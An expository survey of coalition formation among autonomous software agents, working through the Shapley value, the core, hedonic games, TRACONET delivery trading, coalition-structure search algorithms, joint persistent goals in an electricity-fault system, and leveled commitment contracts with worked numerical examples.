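# Coalition formation among autonomous agents in open systems

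## Coalitions, stability and fair shares: the basic ideas

In coalition formation, independent decision-makers join into groups, act together and share what the group earns. Economists first studied it among traders, firms and political parties. In computer science, the decision-makers are agents, meaning programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as finding the cheapest supplier for a firm.

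If one owner runs all the agents, the owner can assign them to teams. Forming teams is harder in an open system, where agents with different owners can enter and leave and no central authority controls them all. In *Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (1998), Sandholm, Larson and colleagues expected the internet to produce many such systems because it let "separately designed agents belonging to different organizations" do business with each other in real time.

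A coalition is a set of agents that have agreed to act together. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2014) describes coalitions as short-lived groups with a purpose. They dissolve when the purpose is gone or when departures make them unprofitable for the remaining members. Members usually coordinate only with one another and usually have no hierarchy among them. Buyers who pool their orders to get a bulk discount form a coalition, and so do sensors that track a moving target together.

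Forming coalitions involves deciding who joins, who gets what, and what keeps the members from leaving. Agents that share one goal need only find the best way to split into teams. Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings point out in *Computational Coalition Formation* that selfish agents also need a rule for sharing the gains, because each must have a reason to take part. Membership and shares depend on each other, because an agent chooses a coalition partly by the share it expects to receive.

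### An example with three agents

In a simple example, three purchasing agents, A, B and C, each work for a different firm. The firms all buy the same part, and the supplier gives discounts on joint orders. An agent that orders alone saves nothing. A and B together save 80 dollars, A and C save 60, B and C save 40, and all three together save 100.

This list of totals is a characteristic function, a rule v that gives the total each possible coalition can earn by itself. Here v(A), v(B) and v(C) are all 0, v(AB) is 80, v(AC) is 60, v(BC) is 40 and v(ABC) is 100. The coalition of all the agents, here ABC, is the grand coalition. The function leaves out many details, including who makes offers to whom and in what order. Serrano (2007) defends this omission in *Cooperative Games*, arguing that a method without those details is worth having because models that follow a negotiation move by move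 give predictions that can change with small details of the procedure.

A coalition structure is a division of all the agents into coalitions. Three agents can form five structures. All three can stay alone (total savings 0), one pair can form and leave the third agent out (80, 60 or 40, depending on the pair), or all three can form the grand coalition (100). Five structures are quick to compare, but twenty agents have 51,724,158,235,372, by Rahwan and colleagues' count, so finding the best one becomes a computing problem as the number of agents grows.

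In this example, the grand coalition earns the most. There is a standard argument that it always should, because a merged group can at worst keep doing what its parts did before. Sandholm and colleagues reply that members of a merged group must exchange more messages and solve a bigger planning problem, and sometimes they risk an antitrust penalty. The example has none of these drawbacks, so all three agents should work together. They still have to decide how to split the 100 dollars.

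### Paying for contribution: the Shapley value

An equal split would give each agent 33.3, but this ignores that each of A's partners does better with A than with the other partner. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed paying each agent its average added value. If the agents enter a room one at a time and each is paid what it adds to the total of those already inside, an agent's Shapley value is its average payment over all possible orders. Shapley wrote in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) that it measures a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

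Three agents can enter in six orders:

| Order of entry | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 80 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 43.3 | 33.3 | 23.3 |

With more agents it is easier to go through the coalitions than through the orders. For an agent i among n agents, the formula is

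$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S \ni i}\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every coalition S that contains i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The term in brackets is what i adds to the others in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those others enter before i. For A, the coalition AB has weight 1/6 and A adds 80; AC has weight 1/6 and A adds 60; ABC has weight 1/3 and A adds 60, the difference between 100 and the 40 that B and C can save without A. A adds nothing when it enters first. The sum is 13.3 + 10 + 20, or 43.3, as in the table.

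Shapley started from conditions that a sharing rule ought to meet, and Serrano lists four. The shares must add up to the whole total. Two agents that add the same amount to every coalition must receive the same share. An agent that adds nothing to any coalition must receive nothing. If the same agents play two games, their shares in the combined game must be the sum of their shares in each. Shapley proved that exactly one rule meets all four. The condition about combined games has little to do with fairness, and Serrano treats it as a mathematical convenience. In 1985 H. Peyton Young derived the same rule without that condition. He also dropped the one about agents that add nothing, and instead required that an agent's share depend only on what it adds to coalitions.

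There is a good case for calling 43.3, 33.3 and 23.3 the fair shares, if fairness means that each agent's share is in line with its contribution. The agents might still reject them.

### Dividing so that nobody leaves: the core

A and B would not, because they receive 76.7 between them under the Shapley value and could save 80 by ordering as a pair. They could drop C, share the extra 3.3 and both be better off.

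The core is the set of divisions of the gains under which no subgroup could earn more by leaving. The idea is older than game theory: Francis Edgeworth described such divisions in 1881, in a study of traders, as "final settlements", and Donald Gillies brought them into game theory in the 1950s. Write a, b and c for the three shares. A division of the 100 is in the core if no share is negative and

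- a + b is at least 80,
- a + c is at least 60,
- b + c is at least 40.

Since the shares add up to 100, these conditions also mean that C can receive at most 20, B at most 40 and A at most 60. The Shapley value gives C 23.3, which is over its limit, so A and B would together get more by forming a coalition without C.

The division 46, 35, 19 is in the core. A and B together receive 81, A and C receive 65, and B and C receive 54, which is more than each pair could get on its own. The core also contains many other divisions, which form a triangle with corners (60, 40, 0), (60, 20, 20) and (40, 40, 20). Stability alone therefore does not determine C's share, which can be anything from nothing to 20 dollars.

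Fairness and stability never conflict in this way in convex games, where an agent always adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group inside it. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, showed that the Shapley value of a convex game is in the core, at the centre of gravity of its corners. The example is not convex. B adds 80 when it joins A, but only 40 when it joins A and C, because C has already brought in part of the discount. If all three together saved 105 instead of 100, the game would still not be convex, but the Shapley value would be 45, 35 and 25, and A and B could no longer gain by leaving.

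The core can also be harsh. In one of Shapley's examples, each person owns one glove, either left or right, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. With eight right gloves and seven left ones, the only division in the core gives each left-glove owner the whole dollar and each right-glove owner nothing, because any right-glove owner who held out for a few cents could be replaced by the one left without a partner. Ray points out in *Lecture Notes on Binding Agreements* that this stays true in very large markets with one extra glove. Under the Shapley value, each right-glove owner gets about 34 cents. Shapley added that the right-glove owners could respond by persuading two of their number to withdraw, which would make left gloves the surplus.

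The division agents reach depends partly on how they are allowed to negotiate. Serrano describes two procedures that economists designed in the 1990s to study this effect. In the one by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, a randomly chosen player proposes a division to everyone still in the game. If anybody refuses, there is some chance that the proposer drops out with nothing and the rest carry on without it. If players do not condition their moves on past rounds, their expected payments are the Shapley value. In the procedure by Motty Perry and Philip Reny, any player can make an offer to any group at any time, and a group that accepts can leave with its earnings. The outcome then lies in the core, as long as the game and every smaller game inside it has one. In the example, A and B can leave together only under the Perry and Reny rules, so C's share has to be lower there than under the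 Hart and Mas-Colell rules.

### When no division is stable

Suppose the supplier now reduces its discount on three-way orders, so that all three agents together save 88 instead of 100, while each pair saves the same as before. Ordering together is still the best outcome, since the next best coalition structure saves only 80.

Add up the three pair conditions. The left-hand sides contain each share twice, and the right-hand sides come to 80 + 60 + 40 = 180. So twice the sum of the shares must be at least 180, and the shares themselves must add up to at least 90. The agents have 88. However they divide it, some pair can do better alone, and the core is empty. (At exactly 90 the core would contain a single division: 50, 30, 10.)

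Ray uses the same addition to show that the core can be empty even when every merger is profitable. Olga Bondareva and Shapley separately proved the general test in the 1960s. In this test, agents can hypothetically split a full day between coalitions, provided that all members of a coalition give it the same fraction of the day. The core contains at least one division exactly when the grand coalition earns at least as much as every such timetable. In the relevant timetable for the example, every agent spends half the day in each of its two pairs, so the pairs earn half of 80, 60 and 40, or 90 in total.

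With an empty core, bargaining might go as follows. Suppose A, B and C agree on 45, 30 and 13. A and B then leave and split their 80 into 48 and 32. C, now with nothing, offers B 35 of the 40 they could save together, and B accepts. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers C 10 of their 60. B then returns to A and offers 52 of their 80. Each deal benefits both parties to it, and the offers never have to stop. Serrano gives a political version, a parliament in which one party holds 35 of the 100 seats and five smaller parties hold 13 each. Any majority can take the whole prize, but another majority can outbid any deal it makes.

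The Shapley value still exists in such games. With 88 dollars, it gives the three agents 39.3, 29.3 and 19.3 dollars. An arbitrator could use it to divide the money, but the agents would need some reason to stick to that division.

A coalition with an empty core need not fall apart. The definition of the core treats a group as ready to leave whenever it can do better immediately, and Ray criticises it for ignoring what happens afterwards. In the sequence above, A gave up 45 dollars by leaving and one move later had nothing. An agent that looked further ahead might have stayed. Ray shows that the core does not change if breakaway groups must be safe from splits among their own members. The difficulty starts when outsiders can make offers to those members, as C did to B. The value of leaving then depends on a chain of later moves, and it is hard to say which chain an agent should expect.

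### Choosing company: hedonic games

Unlike the agents discussed so far, agents often cannot divide a total however they like. The system may impose a fixed sharing rule, or the benefit may be something members cannot transfer to each other, such as faster work. Each agent can then choose only which group to be in. A hedonic game models this situation by assuming that each agent cares only about who is in its own group. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) applies the model to language-model agents and bases their preferences on a coalition's value divided by the number of members.

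With the same equal split, and the grand coalition worth its original 100, the example of the three purchasing agents becomes a hedonic game. Each member gets 40 in AB, 33.3 in the grand coalition, 30 in AC and 20 in BC. A and B therefore prefer AB to any other coalition, while C prefers the grand coalition.

A division into groups is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather move to another group or be alone. (*Testing Stability Properties in Graphical Hedonic Games* (2018) formally treats being alone as a move to an empty coalition.) The grand coalition is Nash-stable because a member could only leave to be alone, and would then save nothing. The structure with A and B together and C outside is not Nash-stable, because C would go from 0 to 33.3 by joining. A and B could not stop C, though each would lose 6.7. *On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014) stresses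 that a Nash-stable division holds even when agents need no permission to join or leave. Nash stability is therefore a natural test for systems with open entry. If A and B could refuse newcomers, the weaker condition of individual stability would apply, and their pair would be stable.

If agents can leave together, A and B would quit the grand coalition because both prefer their pair, and no later offer could tempt either of them to leave that pair. The grand coalition is therefore the only structure here safe from single moves, and A and B with C outside is the only one safe from joint moves. *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) shows that neither kind of stability implies the other, even in much more restricted games. For a designer, it matters a lot whether members can talk to each other before they leave.

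Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable division. This can happen with only two agents, if one wants company and the other wants to be alone. When they are apart, the first joins the second, and when they are together, the second leaves.

### What the standard theory takes for granted

The theory assumes that a single number can express what each coalition can earn, and that every agent knows these numbers. Shapley defined v(S) as what a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do, and he noted that this works best when players can transfer money freely among themselves and lose little by carrying out threats. Often a coalition's earnings depend on what outsiders do. For example, if A and B buy the supplier's whole stock, C has fewer options. Ray objects to one common way of handling this, which is to assume that outsiders will do as much harm as they can to a group that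 leaves, even if they also harm themselves. If one of two competing sellers breaks off talks, it can expect ordinary competition, which may still be profitable, rather than a rival trying to ruin it. In an open system, owners also have reasons to keep their costs and abilities private, so agents have to estimate the coalitions' values, and even the estimates can take more computing than they are worth.

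The set of players is also fixed before the game starts, with one player for each party, and the Shapley value averages each player's marginal contribution over all orderings of that set. In an open system, however, agents come and go while others are still bargaining, and one owner can pose as several agents to collect a larger share.

Cooperative game theory, as Chalkiadakis, Elkind and Wooldridge define it in their textbook on its computational side, studies self-interested agents in settings where binding agreements are possible. An agreement is binding if something outside the parties enforces it, such as a court or the operator of a marketplace. Suppose A, B and C agree to split 100 into shares of 46, 35 and 19, and the supplier pays the whole 100 to A, which is supposed to pass on the other two shares. No subgroup could earn more by leaving, so the split is in the core. But A could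 still keep the 100, and C could claim its 19 without placing the order it promised. C would then be free-riding, which means taking a share of a group's gains without contributing. Choosing a split in the core doesn't prevent either problem, because the theory assumes that members do their part and receive their shares.

The lack of enforcement also weakens breakaway groups. A and B can threaten to leave with 80 only if each trusts the other to share it. Where no court or operator can enforce an agreement on all the owners, the only agreements available are those Serrano calls self-enforcing. An agent will keep such an agreement only as long as it expects to lose by breaking it.

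## Delivery companies: which groups to form when computing is costly

Two delivery companies that consider pooling their parcels must plan the joint routes to learn how much they would save, whereas a purchasing agent can read the value of a joint order off the supplier's price list. Planning the routes means assigning every delivery to a truck and ordering each truck's stops to minimize the total cost. This vehicle routing problem is so hard that software for real fleets looks for a good plan instead of the best one. A coalition's value therefore depends on how well its members can plan and how much they pay for the planning.

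### Trading deliveries one contract at a time

Sandholm (1993) built an early system of this kind, TRACONET, in which the dispatch centres of different companies traded deliveries automatically. Each centre had its own trucks and handled deliveries from certain factories. The centres' areas overlapped, so more than one could often serve the same stop. TRACONET extends the contract net protocol, a procedure from 1980 in which one program announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer picks a contractor. The programs in the original protocol were fully cooperative. Sandholm added prices so that competitors could use it too.

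Each centre has one agent, which plans the centre's own routes first and then looks for deliveries to pass on. It estimates how much it would save by dropping a delivery and announces the delivery to the centres whose area includes the destination, with the saving as the maximum price. Each of their agents estimates what the extra stop would cost and bids that amount if it is below the maximum. After a fixed wait, the announcing agent gives the delivery to the lowest bidder, if the deal would still save money, and releases the other bidders from their bids. If dropping a delivery saves 300 dollars and the winner can add it for 180, the two centres together gain 120. Sandholm's tests set the price halfway between the two figures, which here would be 240 dollars, so each centre would gain 60.

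Splitting the gain equally works only if both agents report their figures honestly. An announcer that understated its saving as 260 would pay 220 instead of 240, and a bidder could also gain by overstating its cost. Sandholm's agents reported the costs they had calculated, but he noted that real competitors would be more likely to pay the winner its bid.

Agents that trade one delivery at a time miss some deals. If a truck is taking two parcels to a distant town, handing one to another centre saves almost nothing because the truck still has to go, but handing over both saves the whole trip. TRACONET can therefore bundle deliveries, using rules of thumb to choose the bundles. It still misses any improvement that needs three centres to swap at once, because every contract has exactly two parties.

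A harder problem comes from binding bids. Let f(T) be the cost of the best routes for a set of deliveries T, let T₀ be the centre's present deliveries, and let P be the deliveries it will win through bids that are still pending. A new delivery d then costs the centre

$$f(T_0\cup P\cup\{d\})-f(T_0\cup P)$$

The centre does not know P when it bids. Delivery d is cheap if the centre already has a truck going that way, but it may be expensive if deliveries from the pending bids fill the truck. A safe bid uses the highest cost over all possible sets P, and an opportunistic bid uses the lowest. As a shortcut, the tests assumed that the centre would win none of its pending bids, so centres sometimes had to take a delivery at a loss. Sandholm considered letting winners refuse, but then the announcing centre would have to keep the delivery in its own plan until the winner confirmed, and that plan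 could change in the meantime. Contracts with a price for leaving, which the next section covers, are another way to deal with the problem.

Agents could join and leave the network while it was running. Before leaving, an agent had to stop announcing and bidding, release any agent that might have a bid pending with it, and then wait for answers to its own bids in case it had won something.

Sandholm's main example used a week of real data from five centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another, with 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles in all. Each agent ran on its own workstation and completed 100 to 200 negotiating cycles in half an hour. Transport costs fell by up to 17 per cent. When agents could have several bids pending at once, costs fell in fewer cycles, but an individual centre's costs sometimes rose temporarily. With one bid and one announcement at a time, every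 centre's costs fell steadily.

The saving was measured against the routes each centre had planned quickly by itself before the trading began. A centre might therefore have achieved some of the saving without a partner by spending more time on its own plan.

### When planning has a price

Sandholm and Lesser (1997), in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, built the cost of planning into the theory of coalitions. They describe each coalition's planning software by its performance profile, which gives the quality of the plan after any amount of computing. Write c_S(r) for the cost of the routes that coalition S has found after r units of computing, and p for the price of a unit. The value of the coalition is then

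$$v_S(p)=-\min_{r\ge 0}\,\bigl[c_S(r)+p\,r\bigr]$$

A coalition's value is negative because it is a cost. More computing makes the routes cheaper, but at some point another hour of computing costs more than it saves. A sensible coalition stops there, usually before it has found perfect routes.

Their core for agents with limited computing is the ordinary core with these values in it. An outcome consists of a coalition structure and a payment x_i for each agent (negative here, since the agents are sharing a cost). It is in the core if

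$$\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ \ge\ v_S(p)\ \text{ for every coalition } S,\qquad \sum_i x_i=\sum_{S\in CS}v_S(p)$$

where CS is the coalition structure that the agents have formed. The only change is that a group thinking of leaving must count the cost of its own planning. Only the cheapest structure can pass. To see this, add up the first condition over the coalitions of the cheapest structure: the agents must together receive at least that structure's total, and no other structure earns as much.

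An invented example shows how the price of computing changes the outcome. Three identical centres can each plan alone, using one hour of computing to get routes that cost 1,000 dollars. Two centres planning jointly need 4 hours and get routes that cost 1,800 dollars in total. All three together need 20 hours and get routes that cost 2,500 dollars in total. Shorter runs produce nothing usable. The total cost for the three centres, including computing, is as follows.

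| Price of an hour | All separate | One pair, one alone | All three together | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 3,030 | 2,850 | 2,700 | not empty |
| 16 dollars | 3,048 | 2,880 | 2,820 | empty |
| 25 dollars | 3,075 | 2,925 | 3,000 | empty |
| 120 dollars | 3,360 | 3,400 | 4,900 | not empty |

The grand coalition always has the best routes, but it is the cheapest arrangement only when an hour of computing costs less than 20 dollars. Above that price, the cost of its 20 hours of planning outweighs the advantage of better routes. Between 20 and 100 dollars, it is cheapest for two centres to form a pair and the third to work alone. Above 100 dollars, all three should work separately.

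As computing costs rise, the grand coalition becomes unstable before it stops being the cheapest arrangement. At 10 dollars the three centres can pay 900 each, and no pair wants to leave because it would pay 920 each on its own. At 16 dollars the grand coalition is still cheapest overall, but the average share is 940 and a pair would pay only 932 each. At 25 dollars the pair pays 950 each and the third centre pays 1,025, so the outsider can always make one member of the pair a better offer, and the bargaining can cycle as it did among the purchasing agents. The outcome becomes stable again only when computing is so expensive that no centre wants a partner.

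The standard argument for merging, that a group can always let its members carry on as before, does not justify the grand coalition here. If the members all went on planning alone, they would be a coalition in name only, and they would have to know in advance that the 20 hours were not worth spending.

Sandholm and Lesser tested the theory on real delivery data from five dispatch centres. The routing problems were too large for any agent to solve exactly with the computers of the time. Sandholm and Lesser studied groups of three centres, groups of four and all five together, with and without a limit on route length. The best coalition structure differed between groups and, in some groups, changed with the price of computing. The first three centres, for example, did best as one coalition at some prices and separately at others. Sandholm and Lesser concluded that both the best structure and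 its stability depend significantly on the performance profiles and the price of computing.

Computing is far cheaper now than it was in 1997, which in the example would favour the grand coalition. But a deadline has much the same effect as a high price. If the trucks have to leave in eight hours, a plan that takes 20 hours to compute is useless, and the centres must again choose between forming pairs and working alone.

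### How much searching a guarantee takes

When the grand coalition is not obviously the best structure, someone has to search for the one that is. Ten centres can form 115,975 structures, and twenty can form roughly 52 trillion. Sandholm and colleagues worked out how much of this search can be skipped while keeping some guarantee about the result, and published the answer in their 1998 paper and a 1999 journal version.

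One approach is to check the grand coalition and every way of splitting the agents into two groups. With n agents, that makes 2^(n−1) structures, or 512 for ten agents and 524,288 for twenty. For twenty agents, this is about one in a hundred million of the possible structures. The best structure checked is worth at least 1/n as much as the best one overall.

The proof is short. Any group of agents, together with everyone outside it, is one of the splits in two, so the search comes across every possible coalition at least once. As long as no coalition has a negative value, a structure is worth at least as much as any single coalition in it, and so no coalition anywhere is worth more than the best total found. The best structure overall contains at most n coalitions. It therefore cannot be worth more than n times that total. (For dispatch centres, the values would have to be savings over working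 alone, with a coalition that loses money counted as zero.)

A smaller search cannot guarantee how close its result is to the best, because any coalition it has not seen could be worth any amount. The search must therefore see every coalition. Each agent can belong to 2^(n−1) different coalitions, since each of the other n−1 agents is either in or out, but it belongs to only one coalition in any given structure. Seeing them all therefore takes at least 2^(n−1) structures. Sandholm and colleagues also proved that the only way to do this in exactly that number is to check the grand coalition and every split into two coalitions. The earlier methods they knew of, including one by Shehory and Kraus, checked fewer structures, and their results could be arbitrarily far from the best.

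A factor of n is a weak guarantee, and the worst case can happen. Suppose that each of twenty agents is worth 1 alone and every larger group is worth nothing. Keeping all the agents separate earns 20, but the best split into two groups earns 1.

Checking one more structure, in which every agent is alone, halves the factor. This structure contains all the one-agent coalitions, so their combined value cannot exceed the best total found. Every other coalition has at least two members, and twenty agents can form at most ten of those. Further improvements take far more computation. The algorithm works through structures with 19 coalitions, then 18, and so on. By the paper's formula, the factor for twenty agents drops to 7 after another 15,865 structures and to 6 after 741,285 more. Rahwan and colleagues consider such guarantees too loose, and mention a case in which the best structure could still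 be worth 12 times the one found. However, the factor describes the worst case, and the structure found may be much better than that.

So far we have taken the view of an outsider who wants the highest total. In an open system, the agents themselves would have to search, and each would rather report a structure that pays it well or leave the work to others. Sandholm and colleagues designed a procedure in which each agent searches an assigned part of the structures and reports the best it has found. One agent, chosen at random, then checks another's part and collects a penalty from that agent if it finds a better structure there than the one reported. With a high enough penalty, agents search honestly almost all the time and checks are rarely needed. The procedure depends on outside enforcement to collect the penalty.

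### What the methods of 2025 and 2026 can handle

Most of the fast methods that are guaranteed to find the best structure rely at least partly on dynamic programming, which works upwards from small coalitions. For each coalition, it compares the value of the whole with the value of every split in two, and records the best result for reuse in larger coalitions. Each agent can be in the first part, in the second part or outside the coalition, so the work for n agents grows as 3^n. Twenty agents require about 3.5 billion steps, which a computer can do quickly, but each further agent triples the number.

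*Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) presents SEFAR, a method that skips some of these steps. SEFAR sorts structures by the sizes of their coalitions. For example, one type divides four agents into a pair and two singles. SEFAR can reach every structure of that type by splitting the grand coalition into two pairs and then splitting one of the pairs, so it never has to consider ways to split a group of three. A preparatory program, run once for each number of agents, works out which sizes to split for the fastest search and divides the work among parallel processes. SEFAR also drops any type whose total value could not beat the best found so far, even if each of its coalitions had the highest value for its size.

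Without that last shortcut, SEFAR took 1.0 second for 20 agents and 7.9 seconds for 22, while an older dynamic-programming method took 3.7 and 24.7 seconds. With it, SEFAR was faster than ODP-IP and BOSS, the strongest exact methods in the tests, on some of the nine kinds of randomly generated coalition values, about level on others, and slower than ODP-IP on one. The tests stopped at 22 agents. If the time keeps tripling with every agent, 30 agents would take about 14 hours, and the computer would also have to store more than a billion coalition values.

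Exact methods stop being practical at around 30 agents, according to Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues (2025) in *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation*. Their approximate method, SALDAE, handles thousands. It starts from one coalition structure, looks at structures it can reach by splitting a coalition or merging two, moves to the most valuable one and repeats. Whenever it finds a new best structure, it also examines the structures on a path between the old best and the new one, in case one of them is better still. Several searches run in parallel and avoid repeating each other's work. SALDAE is less likely to get stuck than an earlier method that could never undo a merger, because it can split a coalition again. Taguelmimt and colleagues report that SALDAE gets better results than the leading rivals when time is limited, based on nine standard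 sets of test problems that include disaster response and the allocation of electric vehicles.

SALDAE does not guarantee how close its result is to the best structure. For a thousand agents, no algorithm could do so without knowing something about the values in advance, because it would have to search at least 2^999 structures, a number with 301 digits.

Majumdar (2025), in *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time*, assumes that a few separate groups of agents have a special synergy. Each of these groups adds a fixed amount to the value of any coalition that contains all its members, and the rest of the value is random noise. Majumdar argues that simple methods which keep picking the most valuable candidate will very probably come close to the best total in a reasonable time, while large classes of exact methods need exponentially long. The result is of little help to delivery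 companies, because in this model the grand coalition contains all the special groups and so earns nearly the best total without any search. The hard cases are those in which a larger group earns less than its parts would separately.

Exact methods like SEFAR also start from a complete table of coalition values, and for dispatch centres, filling in that table takes most of the computing. Twenty centres can form 1,048,575 coalitions, each with its own routing problem. At an hour per problem, one computer would need about 120 years to complete the table. TRACONET's agents did not need this table because they worked out costs only for the deliveries on offer. This gave no measure of how far their trades had left them from the best arrangement, but they had usable routes at every step.

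## Electricity-network agents: joint commitment and the price of leaving

After agents have formed a coalition and agreed on the shares, but before they finish the work, one member may discover that the job is impossible or get a better offer elsewhere. Its commitment determines what the others can then expect of it. One line of research defines this commitment as a shared state of mind that includes a duty to keep the others informed. Another treats it as a contract that either party may leave for a price.

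### What holds a convoy together

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) begins with two drivers, A and B. A leads the way until B recognises the road home. Even if each intends to do its part for as long as the other does, and both know this, the convoy can still break up. If A realises that it does not know where B lives, it will give up the plan, and nothing in the agreement stops it from speeding away without telling B. If B recognises the road, it may pull over to enjoy the view, leaving A unsure why it stopped.

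Problems can arise even if neither driver has learned anything of the kind. If B stops because of engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and drive on. B may foresee that mistake and be afraid to stop. The drivers need to be sure of each other and of how each will interpret the other's actions.

Levesque and colleagues first define commitment for a single agent. The agent believes that a goal p is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, its reason for wanting p, no longer holds. This definition can't be extended to a pair simply by replacing belief with mutual belief, which means that both believe something, both believe that both believe it, and so on without end. If A alone discovers that p is impossible, A has to drop the goal, but under the extended definition the shared goal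 lasts until both of them know.

Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Two agents have a joint persistent goal p, for the reason q, if they meet three conditions:

1. They mutually believe that p is not true now.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. They go on mutually believing that each has p as a *weak goal*, until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds.

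An agent has p as a weak goal if it is in one of these situations:

- It does not believe that p is true yet, and wants p to become true.
- It believes that p is true, and wants both agents to believe this mutually.
- It believes that p will never be true, and wants both agents to believe this mutually.

The duty to tell the other agent comes from the weak goal. When A learns privately that p is impossible, it stops pursuing p but must pursue the goal of making this known to B. Levesque and colleagues prove that A stays committed to this goal until both agents know, provided A does not change its mind about p. The same holds if A learns that p is already true. In the convoy, B must therefore signal when it recognises the road.

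The definition deals less directly with a goal that has become pointless. The commitment ends once both agents believe that q no longer holds, but the definition of a weak goal doesn't cover an agent that finds this out alone. Taken literally, the definition requires that agent to keep working on p until the other one knows too, which gives it a good reason to tell the other.

A member may not quit on suspicion alone, because a single misunderstanding would then break up the group. Even if A thinks that B has given up and is about to say so, A has to carry on until it knows the status of the goal itself. This can waste some effort, but A can count on B to tell it when the work is futile.

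The members also commit to the whole task rather than to their own parts. When two agents agree to lift a piano, neither is committed to lifting one end regardless of what happens at the other. An agent may refuse to lift if it learns that its partner cannot, and it may have to do its own part again if it sees its partner struggle.

### Three agents and a fault in the network

*Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes GRATE*, a working software system with joint commitment built in. It managed faults in an electricity transmission network, in a scenario based on a real application in northern Spain. In an earlier version without joint commitment, agents kept working towards a goal after one of them knew the work was obsolete, or waited for results from a task another agent had dropped.

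Three agents deal with a fault. The monitoring agent reads messages from the network and decides whether they point to a fault. The diagnosis agent looks for the failed equipment, first roughly and then in detail. The blackout agent works out which part of the network is out of service, and the diagnosis agent checks the suspected equipment against that area. The monitoring agent keeps watching, because the fault may turn out to be momentary, or the network may change so much that the diagnosis no longer applies.

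The diagnosis agent notices the need for joint work and asks the agents it thinks can help. It picks as few as possible from those that agree, which saves messages and, Jennings argues, makes default less likely because each member has more to lose. It then agrees on a starting time for each task with the agent concerned. In one example, the blackout agent is asked to work on the fault from time 20 to 35, but it has already planned a check from 19 to 29. The new task has a higher priority than the check (7 versus 6), so the agent moves the check to 36. This pushes a third task, with priority 3, back to 47.

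Jennings extended the commitment from the goal to the plan. A member can drop the goal if the group has achieved it, cannot achieve it or no longer has a reason to. It can drop the plan if the plan would not produce the result, or if somebody cannot carry out a step or has failed to do so as agreed. In each case it must stop its own part, look for a remedy and tell the others what has happened. The duty to tell the others also explicitly covers goals that have become pointless, so if the monitoring agent finds that the alarms did not come from a lasting fault, it has to say so.

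To test the model, Jennings compared three communities of these agents in a simulator. The jointly committed agents followed the rules above. The self-interested agents formed groups and made plans in exactly the same way, but an agent that noticed a problem just stopped work and told nobody. In the third community, agents made no joint commitments and only sent one another data that they believed the recipient could use. Jennings then made the joint work fail for different reasons and at different moments:

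| What goes wrong | Jointly committed | No joint commitment | Self-interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault was only momentary | All stop early | All stop early | Only the monitoring agent stops early |
| The network changes and the plan no longer works | All stop early | All stop early | Only the monitoring agent stops early |
| The diagnosis agent has too little data | All stop early | Only the diagnosis agent stops early | Only the diagnosis agent stops early |
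| The monitoring agent loses its data feed | All stop early | Only the monitoring agent stops early | Only the monitoring agent stops early |

Agents without a joint commitment did well when the bad news was itself useful data, such as a change in the network, because they would have sent that data anyway. They did badly when an agent could not do its job, because none of them had a reason to tell the others.

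Jennings measured wasted effort as the number of processing cycles between something going wrong and an agent stopping work on the joint task. The whole joint action took 68 cycles, each check of the network by the monitoring agent took 7, and a message took 1 to arrive. If the fault was momentary, the jointly committed monitoring agent stopped at the end of its current check, and the diagnosis agent stopped one cycle later. In the self-interested community, the diagnosis agent was not informed and carried on to the end, wasting most of the 68 cycles if the fault vanished at the start.

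Joint commitment helped less when only the diagnosis agent could detect the problem, because that agent found it only at the end of a long task and the others had to wait for its message. But in the other two communities, the monitoring agent would have kept checking forever, so Jennings had to add a time limit of 80 cycles.

In *Using Joint Responsibility to Coordinate Collaborative Problem Solving in Dynamic Environments*, Jennings and Mamdani (1992) varied the chance of failure and averaged the results over 100 runs. The jointly committed agents wasted significantly less effort than the other two communities, and the self-interested agents wasted the most. But the jointly committed agents took longer to start because they had to form a group and agree on a plan each time, and slow messages delayed them more than they delayed the agents without joint commitments.

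These experiments show how much a group loses when its members keep quiet, but not that a self-interested agent would gain by speaking up. Jennings's self-interested agents say nothing because a warning would take effort and bring them no benefit, and his measure of waste leaves that effort out. A company that owns all three agents will use one agent's cycle to save fifty of another's. If the agents had different owners, the monitoring agent's owner would give up a cycle to send the warning, and the diagnosis agent's owner would get the benefit.

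### Leaving for a price

An agent committed to a joint persistent goal cannot leave just because it gets a better offer, because the goal is still achievable and the partner still wants to achieve it. An ordinary binding contract would also hold the agent, even if the partner would gladly release it for a modest payment.

*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) describes contracts that state from the start what each party has to do, the price, and a penalty for each party. Either party can leave without giving a reason, as long as it pays its penalty to the other. If a contract is worth 10 to an agent, an outside offer is worth 15, and the penalty is 3, the agent gets 15 − 3 = 12 by leaving, which is 2 more than by staying.

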